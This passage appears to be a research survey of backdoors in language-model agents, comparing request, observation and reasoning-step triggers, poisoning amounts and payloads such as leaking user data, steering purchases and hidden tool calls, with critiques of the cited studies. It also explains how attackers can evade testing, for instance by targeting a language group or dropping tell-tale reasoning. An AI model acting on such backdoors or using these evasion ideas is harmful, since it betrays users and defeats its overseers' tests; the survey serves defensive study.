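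*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* calls this kind of trigger explicit, defines it as a unique or rare pattern that someone deliberately inserts, and counts BadAgent as an example. But the trigger in BadAgent's published operating-system example is the phrase "you know" at the end of a request, which an innocent user could easily write. Wang and colleagues measured the zero rate without the trigger, so it does not cover a user who types the phrase by accident. The word "sneakers" fits the definition even less well, because customers type it themselves.

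Who is harmed depends on whether the trigger is a rare string or an ordinary word. An attacker who uses a rare string needs access to the input of someone else's agent, and the main victim is usually whoever deployed the agent, such as the owner of a server on which an operating-system agent runs a malicious program. If the trigger is an ordinary word, the attacker needs no access once the backdoor is in place. The victims are then the agent's own users, who pay for a worse product or lose their data, and Yang and colleagues argue that the harm can therefore spread throughout society.

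It also changes how often the payload fires. If `r` is the share of requests that contain the trigger and FTR is the false trigger rate, then:

```
share of runs with the payload = r × ASR + (1 − r) × FTR
```

For a rare string, `r` is practically zero among ordinary users. Suppose instead that the trigger is a mention of sneakers, which appears in 2% of requests to a shopping agent. The agent with 50 poisoned traces had an ASR of 100% and bought Adidas in 0.5% of requests without the trigger, so the payload would occur in about 2.5% of runs. The attacker cannot choose when ordinary users activate the backdoor, or turn it off. Such a trigger therefore suits small, repeated gains, such as steering purchases, better than a single destructive act that would make people stop using the agent.

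A trigger that fires often is easier to discover, at least in principle. If 2% of requests mention sneakers, a tester who sends 150 typical requests has a 95% chance of including at least one. A tester could send millions of requests without ever typing "xyz123". But the tester also has to recognise the payload. An agent that buys real sneakers from a well-known brand looks normal in any one run, and the bias shows only when someone counts brands over many purchases or compares the agent with an untampered copy.

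A backdoor may also respond to more than its intended trigger. In the sneakers experiment, all the false triggers were requests for shoes. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested a classifier that flags prompt injections. A citation of one numbered document in the RFC series, which contains internet standards, made the classifier pass malicious text as harmless. With enough poisoning, citations of any RFC worked 96% of the time on average, so a tester could find the backdoor without knowing the exact number. Similar citations from other standards bodies worked 17% of the time.

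In a smaller model from another family, the trigger became the common word "per", the first word of the rare citation the attacker had chosen. The backdoor activated about 90% of the time when text opened with "per" and 5% of the time when it opened with something else.

Lelle also tried a longer trigger phrase made mostly of common English words. Its average ASR was 79%, against 100% for the RFC citation with the same number of poisoned examples. No other category of test phrase set off the backdoor, and one of Lelle's two detection statistics failed completely on it. These results show that common words can make a backdoor less reliable but harder to find for a tester who doesn't know the phrase. They come from a classifier that answers with one word, so they may not carry over to agents.

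### Sets of keywords

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 call their triggers "semantic", but they use the word for quite different things. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack called Back-Reveal, in which a semantic trigger is a set of one to five words from a particular field. The request must contain all of them, anywhere and in any order. One trigger for people who stream video is "OBS", a recording program, together with "Twitch", a streaming site. For people who care for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, one trigger is the drug name "donepezil" and another is "memory" together with "care". There are also triggers for students of machine learning.

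The payload steals personal data. At step 1 the agent looks up information about the user in its memory, and at step 2 it sends this to the attacker's server in a web request that resembles a search. It then answers the user's question helpfully. The payload begins at step 1 because the lookup serves the attacker, even though an agent without the backdoor might make the same lookup.

Zhang and Pei tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using made-up user data. The attack success rate was between 94.3% and 98.8% and rose slightly with each added keyword. The false trigger rate fell from 0.8–1.2% with one keyword to 0.1–0.3% with two or more.

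Differences in trigger design and data may explain why Zhang and Pei saw these gains while Yang and colleagues found that a broader trigger lowered the ASR to 68%. Yang and colleagues let any one of several words activate the backdoor, whereas Zhang and Pei required every word in the set. Zhang and Pei also used far more data, with 2,500 poisoned examples for each of 50 keyword sets per field. That amount is realistic for an attacker who trains and publishes a whole model, but less so for one who slips a few traces into someone else's data.

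False trigger rates matter most when the real trigger is rare. If one request in 1,000 contained the keyword, a single-word trigger with a false trigger rate of 1.2% would misfire about 13 times for every intended activation, and a two-word trigger with a rate of 0.3% would misfire about three times. An attacker can improve this ratio by choosing the audience. Zhang and Pei assume that the attacker publishes the model as an assistant for a particular field, which means many of its users will type the keywords.

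That same choice makes the measured false trigger rates less informative. Zhang and Pei measured them on 5,000 general-purpose requests. The hard cases are requests from the same field that contain only some of the keywords, such as a caregiver's question that mentions memory but not care. The clean examples in the training data were meant to reduce false triggers in such cases, but the published rates do not show how well they did.

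*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats Back-Reveal as strong evidence that such an attack is feasible, but not that it is common. The attack needs an agent that can both read stored user information and send requests to an unapproved server. A developer can avoid giving an agent both abilities.

The older Composite Backdoor Attack, described by Xu and Parhi, also requires several keys. It distributes them across different components of the prompt, so part of the trigger may be outside the user's request. Its training data includes prompts with only some of the keys, on which the model must behave normally. Back-Reveal's trigger can also come from outside the request during a conversation, because the attacker's server can return text containing the keywords and reactivate the backdoor without the user repeating them.

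### Topic, style and language

A defender who knew Back-Reveal's keywords could search requests for them, but other semantic triggers have no fixed words. In Virtual Prompt Injection, the main example of a semantic trigger in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, the trigger is a topic, such as a certain political figure. The model then responds as if the prompt also contained a hidden instruction, for example to write about that person with a certain slant.

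The trigger can also be the way a request is written. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses African American Vernacular English as a trigger for biased output. This trigger is spread over many words, so no single word looks suspicious. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) links the payload to the emotional style of the input, without relying on shared words or a shared sentence pattern. Both papers study language models rather than agents.

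*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* studies agents with backdoors triggered by requests written in French, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic or a formal, bureaucratic register. The payloads include transferring money, changing a password and emailing an outsider. In an agent based on Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, these triggers activated the backdoor close to 100% of the time, and it almost never activated without them. The poisoned traces also taught the agent to announce in its reasoning that it had detected the trigger, so that the researchers could measure recognition separately from action. A real attacker would have a motive to leave out the announcement, because anyone reading the reasoning would notice it.

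An attacker who uses a language or dialect as the trigger can target its speakers without knowing anything else about them, and those speakers cannot avoid the trigger by choosing different words. The backdoor may fire on nearly every request they make and on almost none from anyone else. Average figures for all users can then look normal while one group bears almost all the harm. A backdoor triggered by Arabic will not appear if developers test only in English, because `r` is zero however many requests they send.

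## Triggers in web pages, files and tool results

An observation trigger is a trigger that appears in a web page, a file listing, a screenshot or any other result an agent receives after an action. An agent reads far more text than its user types. A request for running shoes may be one line long, but the search results and product pages can run to thousands of words, most of them written by strangers.

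The user's request contains no trigger, and the agent's first thought and action are normal because it has not observed anything yet. The payload can begin no earlier than step 2. A filter that checks requests for suspicious words, languages or styles would find nothing.

### The changed training objective

For a request trigger, Yang and colleagues trained the agent to misbehave after a tampered request, `q*`. For an observation trigger they keep the ordinary request, `q`. In the same shortened notation as before, fine-tuning now increases:

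```
E [ Π(i = 1 to j) π(ta_i | q, h_i)  ×  Π(i = j+1 to N) π(ta*_i | q, h_i) ],   j ≥ 1
```

The symbols mean the same as before. The trigger has no symbol of its own, but it is in the observation `o_j`, the last part of the history `h_{j+1}`, so the agent reads it just before its first malicious step.

Under this objective, the agent always misbehaves one step after the trigger appears, but the trigger step `j` can vary. If Adidas sneakers are on the first page of search results, `j` is 1 and the agent misbehaves at step 2. If they first appear on the third page, after two clicks on "next", `j` is 3. The agent has to respond correctly to each new observation, whereas a request trigger is in its input from the start.

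Some runs never reach the trigger. Yang and colleagues therefore kept only test requests for which a normal search returned Adidas sneakers, since the backdoor could not activate on any others. Their attack success rate (ASR) describes only runs in which the trigger appeared. Estimating the harm in a real shop would require multiplying the ASR by the share of runs that reach the trigger. If 30% of sneaker searches returned an Adidas product, an ASR of 78% would mean a steered purchase in about 23% of those searches.

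### Who can set it off

Anyone who controls a page, listing or tool that the agent reads can activate an observation trigger. Wang and colleagues call this a passive attack and tested it on two tasks in 2024. In the web-navigation task, Mind2Web, the agent finds the attacker's invisible button in a page's code and clicks it. The button might start a phishing attack, and even a button that does nothing can leave the agent clicking in a loop. In the shopping task, the attacker lists a particular product, and the agent buys it.

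With half of the training data poisoned, the passive backdoors fired in 91–100% of triggered runs across three models and two fine-tuning methods, and never fired without the trigger. The web-navigation figures may rest on very few examples, because the published scores for correct steps on clean web pages (53.8%, 69.2%, 76.9%, 84.6% and 92.3%) are all multiples of 1/13.

In Yang and colleagues' shop, the trigger is a well-known brand that the shop already sells, so the attacker doesn't have to list anything but gives up control over when the backdoor activates. *AgentRAE* (2026) argues that text triggers in an agent's input leave the attacker with little control over when they activate. It presents a backdoor for phone agents that work from screenshots. The trigger is a notification, so the attacker can choose when to send it.

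*SlowBA* (2026) also targets agents that work from screenshots. The attacker can change the screen, for example by adding a pop-up or a coloured bar, but cannot access the user's request. The payload is a slow response, so someone who checks only whether the agent acted correctly could miss it.

### The 2024 shopping results

Yang and colleagues used the same model, training data and numbers of poisoned traces as in their request-trigger experiment. Here the agent was supposed to search normally and react only if Adidas products appeared in the results. The last column gives the earlier ASRs for comparison.

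| Extra traces | ASR | Requests completed | Reward | ASR with a request trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 86% | 64.5 | 0% |
| 50 clean | 7% | 86% | 54.8 | 0% |
| 5 poisoned | 17% | 82% | 45.2 | 37% |
| 10 poisoned | 48% | 94% | 49.8 | 51% |
| 20 poisoned | 49% | 92% | 48.4 | 73% |
| 30 poisoned | 50% | 91% | 44.9 | 83% |
| 40 poisoned | 78% | 89% | 38.6 | 100% |
| 50 poisoned | 78% | 89% | 40.0 | 100% |

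The result for 5 poisoned traces is hard to interpret because it is only 8 to 10 points above the clean agents, and with 100 test requests, chance could explain much of that difference. The backdoor is clear with 10 or more traces.

The ASR then stays at about 50% until it jumps to 78% with 40 traces. The plateau may be real, but Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it may also be noise.

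As with the request trigger, the agents completed most purchases but chose worse products. The agent with 50 poisoned traces had a reward of 40.0, compared with 54.8 for the agent with 50 extra clean traces. The extra clean traces alone had lowered the reward by almost 10 points, so comparing the backdoored agent only with the original one would overstate the backdoor's effect.

The observation trigger seemed to disturb the agent's other work less than the request trigger did. With 50 poisoned traces, the agent with the observation trigger scored 17.6 on knowledge-graph questions and 26.0% on database tasks, while the agent with the request trigger scored 12.2 and 23.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the first step stays normal and so guides the later steps correctly. That is plausible, but with 5 poisoned traces, the agent with the observation trigger did worse than the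 other agent on both database and operating-system tasks.

### Are observation triggers harder to learn?

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents learn to respond to triggers in observations less easily than to triggers in requests. With 50 poisoned traces, the ASR was 78% for observation triggers and 100% for request triggers. The gap widened when they added general conversations to the training data (64% against 99%) and shrank when they broadened the trigger to shirts, boots and other goods (61% against 68%). The smaller gap could be due to chance if each figure is based on about 100 requests. The published rewards and completion rates for the two agents in the broader test are also identical, perhaps because of a copying error.

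Even the large gaps may have little to do with the trigger's location, because the payloads differ. With the request trigger, the agent only has to add a fixed word to its search, and the results then favour the brand. With the observation trigger, it has to find an Adidas product in a mixed list and choose it over better matches, which could be harder to learn wherever the trigger was.

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In the setting Wang and colleagues label 20% poisoning, their web-navigation backdoor reached 91%, while their operating-system backdoor, whose trigger is in the request, reached 35%. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training samples and reached 99.1% in WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks.

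| Experiment | Trigger | Payload | Poisoned data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, request | The word "sneakers" | Add a brand to the search | 50 traces (2.6%) | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues, observation | A brand in the search results | Choose that brand | 50 traces (2.6%) | 78% |
| Wang and colleagues, request | A phrase in the request | Download and run a program | Labelled 20% | 35% |
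| Wang and colleagues, observation | A hidden button | Click the button | Labelled 20% | 91% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, observation | A hidden passage of text | Send the user's goal to a server | 454 samples (1%) | 99.1% |

These figures do not refute Yang and colleagues either. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the hidden button is both the trigger and the target, so the payload is a single click on an object in front of the agent, while the operating-system agent has to write out a command. The fine-tuning method also matters, since the gap between 35% and 91% appears only with AdaLoRA. With QLoRA, all three of Wang and colleagues' tasks, including the shopping task, reached 100% in the same setting.

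Comparing Boisvert and colleagues' 1% with Yang and colleagues' 2.6% is misleading because the training sets differ in size, and the 1% amounts to about nine times as many poisoned examples. Each example is a whole shopping trace in Yang and colleagues' study but a single pair of observation and action in Boisvert and colleagues'. Boisvert and colleagues also used a newer model and a trigger hundreds of tokens long instead of a brand name, and they did not test the same backdoor with its trigger in the request.

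Success rates for attacks through the same location can differ by more than the disputed gap between locations. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks through tools, using the same coding tasks and the same model, GPT-5 mini. One succeeded 79% of the time and the other 4%. They also compared stages of an agent's work. With a GPT-based agent, triggers persisted into later steps in 78% of attacks on memory, 60% of attacks through tools and 44% of attacks on planning. But they used different attacks at each stage, so these figures don't isolate the effect of location.

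Hu and colleagues came closer to testing position alone. They put their rare string in a block of context after the user's task, such as a log excerpt, and it fired the backdoor in at least one of 32 attempts for 10.5% of prompts. When they inserted the string at a random position in the same tasks, it did so for 12.5%. Position made little difference, but both versions were part of the prompt and neither was a real tool result. Their much more successful trigger, the company's file path, differed from the rare string in both wording and location.

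Yang and colleagues' claim therefore holds for their shopping agent but remains unproven beyond it. A fair test would keep the trigger text, payload and number of poisoned traces the same, and change only whether the trigger appears in the request or in a tool result. Until someone runs that test, defenders have no good reason to treat observation triggers as less reliable than request triggers.

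### Amount of data, wording and model size

Boisvert and colleagues measure in the most detail what makes an observation trigger work. Their customer-service agent uses tools to look up and change orders in τ-Bench, a benchmark with a simulated customer. The trigger resembles a privacy notice and appears in the customer record that a lookup returns. When the agent reads it, the agent sends the customer's data to the attacker's server and then continues with the order.

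The sharp threshold described earlier, between 80 and 100 poisoned samples, comes from this agent. A hundred samples is 2.5% of the clean training set. The web agent needed more samples but a smaller share. Its backdoor began to succeed at 225 samples, or 0.5%, and reached an ASR of 99.1% at 454. Neither a count nor a percentage from one task predicts the threshold in another. Boisvert and colleagues repeated their tests several times but do not report repeating the training at each poisoning level, so the threshold might differ in another training run.

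The trigger's wording had a surprisingly large effect. In the web setting, Boisvert and colleagues compared an ordinary passage about website accessibility with a string of random-looking identifiers, hiding each in the page at two lengths.

| Trigger | ASR at 5% poisoning | ASR at 25% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful, 100 tokens | 98.2% | About 100% |
| Meaningful, 500 tokens | 90.9% | About 100% |
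| Random, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

They suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. The setting may add to the difficulty, because the agent reads each page as a long list of elements with identification numbers and web addresses, and another string of identifiers may not stand out. Attackers therefore have a reason to choose fluent, harmless-looking text, which is also harder for a human reviewer to notice. With the 100-token random trigger, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 25% also cut normal task success from 21.6% to 11.4%.

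The payload also matters. When Boisvert and colleagues replaced the data leak with a redirection to the attacker's website, the ASR at 5% poisoning was 69%, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. The agent can return to its task after a leak, which takes one extra action, but a redirection moves it off the site where the task has to be done.

They also compared four sizes of the same model family, Qwen 2.5, on the customer-service tasks with 5% poisoning. The 3-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 47%, while the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all reached 99.7%. With 25% poisoning the smallest model also reached 99.7%, so its size gave some protection only at the lower poisoning rate. Finding out whether the three larger models differ in susceptibility would take a test with fewer poisoned samples, because all three were already close to 100%.

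A backdoor learned on one kind of task can carry over to another. Boisvert and colleagues trained agents on retail traces, 5% of them poisoned, then gave them airline tasks with the trigger present. The 7-billion-parameter agent leaked data in 82% of cases and the 3-billion-parameter agent in 1%. With 50% poisoning, the figures rose to 98% and 55%. The association the larger model learned depended less on the retail setting.

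### Unfamiliar code repositories

Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned models released in 2024. *Kerkoporta*, from November 2026, tests observation triggers in two newer models, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. Both write a long chain of reasoning before they act and work as coding agents in commercial and open-source software.

In its running example, a user asks the agent to find leftover to-do notes in a project. The agent searches the files, and one of the results contains the trigger. The agent then issues the malicious tool call alongside its next normal search, and its final reply mentions only the notes.

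*Kerkoporta* tests backdoors separately on new tasks from the collection used for training and on five real open-source repositories that were not in the training data, a distinction earlier work mostly did not make. On the new tasks, the backdoors succeeded in 86–100% of cases at the two higher poisoning rates. On the repositories, the ASR was 0% with up to 10% poisoning, 33–63% with 25%, and 84–95% with 50%. Testing on tasks similar to the training data can therefore greatly overstate how well an attack would work on a victim's own files.

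These percentages are relative to about 2,400 clean traces, so 50% means 1,200 poisoned traces. The training set also contains a clean copy of each poisoned trace, without the trigger or the payload. Poisoned traces therefore make up a quarter of the training set at the highest rate, 50%, and a sixth at the 25% rate.

The clean copies show the agent what to do when it receives almost the same tool result without the trigger. Without these copies, it might learn to misbehave after any file search. In 11 of the 12 main combinations of model, payload and poisoning rate, the backdoor never fired without the trigger. In the other, it fired in 5% of clean runs, all in one repository.

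An adaptation of BadAgent's training method did far worse on the unfamiliar repositories, with an ASR of 1% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger. Its poisoned traces left out the reasoning that mentions the trigger and payload, which the successful version includes. High success rates from 2024 therefore do not show that the same simple method works on a current reasoning model.

This seems to conflict with Boisvert and colleagues' finding that 100 samples were enough, but they tested a customer-service agent on tasks from the same benchmark as its training traces. Their airline result is closer to a test on unfamiliar tasks, and the 7-billion-parameter agent still reached 82% there with 200 poisoned samples. The models, triggers and tasks all differ, so it is unclear which difference explains why *Kerkoporta* needed much more poisoned data.

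The software around the model also affects how often an observation trigger works. The poisoned traces came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one comparison, the two models had attack success rates of 97% and 91% in Claude Code. The rates fell to 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source alternative, and to 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex, where the model has to write shell commands in a different form.

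An attacker can turn this dependence into part of the trigger. *Kerkoporta* trained two more models to misbehave only if the tool result contained the trigger and the agent's list of available tools included a particular tool. When that tool was listed, the ASR was 63% for the smaller model and 95% for the larger, compared with 0% for both when it was not. The tool list is in the agent's input from step 0, but the trigger is complete only when the tool result arrives, so the delay counts from that step.

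### Environment poisoning

In the attacks so far, the attacker either tampers with the training traces or trains the model. Boisvert and colleagues show that with environment poisoning, control over a web page or tool can be enough both to plant the backdoor and to trigger it.

The attack targets developers who train a smaller student model on a teacher model's traces. The attacker puts a prompt injection into something the teacher will read. If the teacher follows the injection, its trace contains the injected text followed by the malicious action. The developer adds the trace to the training set, and the student learns to take that action when the text appears. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the training set, but the attack works only if the teacher reads the attacker's content and the student encounters the trigger after deployment, for example on the same page.

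For the customer-service agent, the attacker controlled one tool and added instructions to the data it returned. This poisoned about 200 of the 4,000 collected traces. The 7-billion-parameter student model then leaked customer data in every test task.

In the web version, poisoned data faced more obstacles. Llama-3.1-70B explored websites without fixed goals, a second copy of the model described what each run had achieved, and a third scored how well the run fitted that description. Only runs with high scores entered the training set. Even so, 1,242 poisoned samples got through, or 2.3% of the total. After training on this set, Llama-3.1-8B sent its user's goal to the attacker in 92% of tasks.

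Both students also improved at their intended tasks. Their success rates rose from 23% to 44% in customer service and from under 1% to 16% on the web, so a developer would see that fine-tuning had helped. However, these figures compare the students with their performance before fine-tuning, so they do not show whether poisoned traces led to worse performance than clean ones would have.

### Is this only prompt injection?

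Boisvert and colleagues raise the objection that an untampered agent might also follow a malicious instruction it reads, as the deployed student does. They answer with the comparison described earlier, in which poisoned fine-tuning raised the injected text's success rate from 17% to 100% in customer service and from 41% to 92% on the web.

The comparison shows that the students were far more likely to obey this text after training. The attacker therefore gains a dependable injection in place of an unreliable one. The students keep this weakness even if the website's owner removes the text after the traces have been collected.

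Boisvert and colleagues report no student that was fine-tuned on clean traces and then given the same injection, so their results do not establish how much of the rise came from the poison. Fine-tuning taught the students to use their tools, and a more capable agent may also be better at carrying out an injected instruction. Greater capability is unlikely to explain the whole rise on web tasks, because the untrained student already obeyed the injection in 41% of them while completing fewer than 1% of its assigned tasks. The missing control matters more in customer service, where the rise was steeper.

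The experiment also doesn't show whether the students learned to link this particular text to this particular action, as in a backdoor, or became more obedient to injected instructions in general. Testing them with other injections, or with a trigger that contains no instruction, would help to tell these apart. In defining the attack, Boisvert and colleagues treat the trigger and the injection as separate pieces of text, which would let an attacker drop the injection after training. In their experiments, though, they used one text as both and inserted all of it again at test time.

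For observation triggers in general, their direct-poisoning experiment is better evidence against the objection. Its trigger was the privacy notice, which contains no instructions. An agent fine-tuned with 40 poisoned samples never leaked data after seeing the notice, while an agent fine-tuned with 100 leaked it in 97% of tasks. Both agents had the same kind of training and saw the same text, so the difference came from the additional poisoned samples.

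## Reasoning as trigger, as link and as the place of harm

An agent writes a thought before each action, and some models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. A trigger can appear in this text, as it can in a request or on a web page. But papers use names such as "reasoning backdoor" and "thought attack" for three different things. In some attacks, the trigger is in the request, and only the harm occurs in the reasoning or the actions. In others, the attacker plants a reasoning step that links a trigger in the request to the payload. Only a few attacks use a reasoning-step trigger, which first appears in the model's own reasoning.

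### Harm on the way to a correct answer

The Thought-Attack of Yang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, steers translation requests to one particular tool while the translation stays correct. In the notation of their other two objectives, fine-tuning increases:

```
E [ Π(i = 1 to N−1) π(ta*_i | q, h_i)  ×  π(ta_N | q, h_N) ]
```

The malicious steps, `ta*_i`, run up to step `N−1`, and the final answer, `ta_N`, is normal. The request `q` has no asterisk because the attacker doesn't change it. For simplicity, the formula treats every step before the last as malicious, but an attacker could change only some of them.

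The 2024 experiment used Llama-2-7B and about 4,000 traces from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks. Eighty of the traces were translation tasks. Three tools could translate, and the attacker's chosen tool was Translate_v3. Yang and colleagues raised the share of the 80 traces that called Translate_v3 from 0% to 100% and split the rest equally between the other two.

Each agent handled 100 translation requests. The poisoned agents were more likely than the clean agent to call the target tool at least once, and also more likely to use only that tool. They completed about as many tasks as the clean agent.

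The name "Thought-Attack" can only refer to the payload, because the trigger is in the request. Even for the payload, the name is a little misleading, because the harm occurs when the agent calls the tool and sends the user's text to a third party, not when it merely mentions the tool in a thought.

Whether this is a backdoor is debatable. When all 80 translation traces call Translate_v3, the training set contains no example of an agent translating with another tool, so the agent learns only one way to translate. A developer who chose the tool for its price would produce the same data and the same agent, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the technique could help build personalised agents. Lowering the share of traces that call the target tool doesn't add a hidden condition either. If half the traces call it and nothing in the requests sets them apart, the agent can learn to use the tool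 some of the time, but not when to use it.

The usual definition does fit if translation counts as the trigger, since the agent handles films and maps normally and someone planted the preference. But by that standard, any skill taught with bad intentions would be a backdoor. A tester can find the preference with any translation request but cannot find out who runs the tool by testing the agent. A clearer backdoor would make the agent use the attacker's tool only for certain texts, for example those about a particular company, and other tools for the rest.

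In other attacks, the payload is a change to the reasoning itself. *Rethinking Reasoning* describes one backdoor that makes a model write needlessly long reasoning and another that makes it skip reasoning. In *Unreal Thinking* (2026), a trigger added to the prompt changes both the reasoning and the final output.

### A planted step between trigger and payload

Chain-of-thought prompting shows a model a few worked examples, with their reasoning steps, before the real question. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, planted a backdoor in those examples without touching the model's weights. Some of the examples changed as follows:

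```
normal:    [ question,           step 1, …, step M,               answer ]
poisoned:  [ question + trigger, step 1, …, step M, planted step, wrong answer ]
```

The trigger was an emoticon or a rare phrase such as "in arcane parlance". In arithmetic tasks, the planted step multiplied the result by 2.1. When the trigger appeared in a new question, the model wrote the same kind of step and gave the inflated answer. The attacker must be able to edit the prompt, for instance by selling prompt-writing services or intercepting messages.

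Across six sets of reasoning questions, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 76.6% for Llama 2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM 2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. When the examples contained the trigger and a wrong answer but no planted reasoning step, the ASR never exceeded 18.3%.

That comparison slightly favours the planted step, because the ASR depends partly on whether the model wrote that step. The share of questions where the model gives exactly the attacker's answer is a fairer measure. On grade-school maths problems with the phrase trigger, GPT-4 gave that answer 90.3% of the time with the planted step and 4.8% without it.

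The step helps because the model has to work out the attacker's rule from a handful of examples. If only the answers are wrong, each example shows sound reasoning followed by a result that contradicts it, and nothing explains what the wrong answers have in common. The planted step states the operation and ties it to the trigger. It also splits one hard prediction into two easier ones:

```
P(target answer | trigger) ≈ P(planted step | trigger) × P(target answer | planted step)
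```

The formula ignores runs that reach the target answer without the planted step. The model can easily copy a step that the examples always show after the trigger and then multiply by 2.1, but it still has to solve the original problem to give the exact target answer. On MATH, a set of harder problems, Llama 2 had an ASR of 89.1% but gave the exact target answer only 6.7% of the time, mostly because it got the original problem wrong.

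Xiang and colleagues also scrambled all the words in the examples' reasoning steps but left the questions and answers unchanged. On true-or-false questions, GPT-4's ASR fell from 99.1% to 0.7%, while scrambling clean examples in the same way lowered its accuracy only from 82.8% to 79.0%. This supports the explanation, although part of the fall in ASR may again occur because the score depends on the planted step.

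The trigger's position in the request mattered for some tasks. On the grade-school maths problems, the typed face worked 97% of the time at the end of the question, where it appeared in the examples, but only 6% of the time in the middle and 10% at the beginning. Position made almost no difference on the true-or-false questions.

Fine-tuning can link a trigger directly to a payload because it adjusts the weights over many examples, but writing the link into the reasoning may also help. In *Kerkoporta*'s experiments with coding agents, poisoned traces worked far better when their reasoning mentioned the trigger and payload.

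Zhang and colleagues' Plan-of-Thought backdoor adapts BadChain to agents by planting a step in the agent's plan that calls for the attacker's tool. A run counts as a success if the agent uses that tool. The ASR averaged 42.1% over 13 models but varied widely among them.

| Model | Normal tasks completed | ASR of direct prompt injection | ASR of the Plan-of-Thought backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 60.35% | 100% |
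| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 95.45% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.5% | 86.15% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 90.75% | 17.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 98.4% | 8.25% |

The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo seem to be low mostly because these models didn't copy the planted step from the examples into their own plans. Each model refused about one triggered task in nine, which explains only part of the gap. Inability to use the attacker's tools doesn't explain it, since both models used them readily when an injected instruction told them to.

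### Triggers in the model's own reasoning

*DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the trigger in the model's reasoning. The attacker is a developer who publishes a customised chatbot, such as those in OpenAI's GPT Store, and hides a conditional rule in its instructions. The attack changes neither the model's weights nor the user's request. One rule makes the model change a calculation whenever a plus sign appears in its working. A user might ask, without using a plus sign, how many strawberries three people picked altogether. The model then writes a plus sign while working out the answer, which activates the backdoor.

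Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trigger by when they take effect. If `r_i` is a normal reasoning step and `r*_i` an altered one, the reasoning looks like this:

```
instant:        r_1, …, r_(i−1), r*_i, …, r*_n
retrospective:  r_1, …, r_n, r*_(n+1), …, r*_(n+m)
```

An instant trigger changes the step in which it appears and the steps that build on it. With a retrospective trigger, the model finishes its normal reasoning, checks whether the trigger occurred, and adds altered steps if it did. All of these steps belong to a single answer, so an agent's trace would record them within one thought, with a delay of 0. The record should therefore also include their position in the reasoning.

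Guo and colleagues measure activation separately from harm. Their trigger success rate (TSR) is an F1 score:

```
TSR = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Precision is the share of activations in which the trigger was present. Recall is the share of runs with the trigger in which the backdoor activated. ASRt is the share of activated runs that end in a wrong answer or, for some triggers, in the specific answer the attacker wanted.

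On five sets of arithmetic questions, the TSR averaged 90–92% across five models and the ASRt averaged 71–88%. Weaker models often detected the trigger without carrying out the payload. On a task of joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 had a TSR of 81.5% but an ASRt of only 15.4%, while o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, had a TSR of 100% and an ASRt of 99.3%.

These scores are hard to compare with an ordinary ASR. An F1 score combines missed and false activations and isn't a share of runs, so multiplying it by the ASRt doesn't give the chance that a triggered run goes wrong. In one test with GPT-4o, a TSR of 86% came with 2 missed activations and 13 false ones, which implies that more than a fifth of all activations happened without the trigger. Without the instruction to check the finished reasoning, false activations rose to 44.

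When a trigger only has to cause a wrong answer, the model's ordinary mistakes inflate the ASRt. GPT-3.5 got 58% of one set of multiple-choice maths problems wrong before any tampering, so the backdoor accounts for only part of its 71.5% ASRt on that set.

Guo and colleagues also recorded the reasoning step at which the backdoor activated, using 125 maths questions and GPT-4o. When the trigger appeared in step 1 or 2, it activated the backdoor about half the time, compared with 93.8% in step 3 and at least 90% after that. They suggest this is because later steps bring together earlier results. But most questions needed only two or three steps, so the later figures come from few cases.

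A reasoning-step trigger makes testing less predictable because the same question can lead to different reasoning. One run may solve a problem by addition and another by multiplication, and only the first would contain the plus sign that acts as the trigger. An attacker can exploit this by choosing sample questions for a chatbot to show new users that rarely lead to addition, so a developer's own sample questions are a poor test for a backdoor. Addition appeared in the reasoning for 23% of randomly chosen sample questions, but only 4% of those selected to avoid it.

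Two comparisons of DarkMind with BadChain test triggers in the user's question rather than triggers that the model writes in its own reasoning. In one, the trigger was the word "of", and DarkMind reached 93% and BadChain 52%. In the other, all the attacks used a rare phrase that the researchers had added to the question. DarkMind worked 96% of the time and BadChain about 10%, but BadChain had only one worked example to learn from instead of several. Both comparisons show that an explicit hidden instruction can work better than examples.

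Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, planted the association in the weights instead. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples with clean questions and final answers but poisoned reasoning. The reasoning began with one maths problem, followed by a claim that it was equivalent to another and a solution to that other problem. One group of examples led from factorials to Fibonacci numbers, another from Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, and a third from Lucas to Mersenne numbers.

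The question triggers the first jump. If the model starts with factorials and jumps to Fibonacci numbers, the Fibonacci problem is now in its reasoning and could trigger a second jump. The trigger for that second jump would be a reasoning step, and no training example contained the whole chain.

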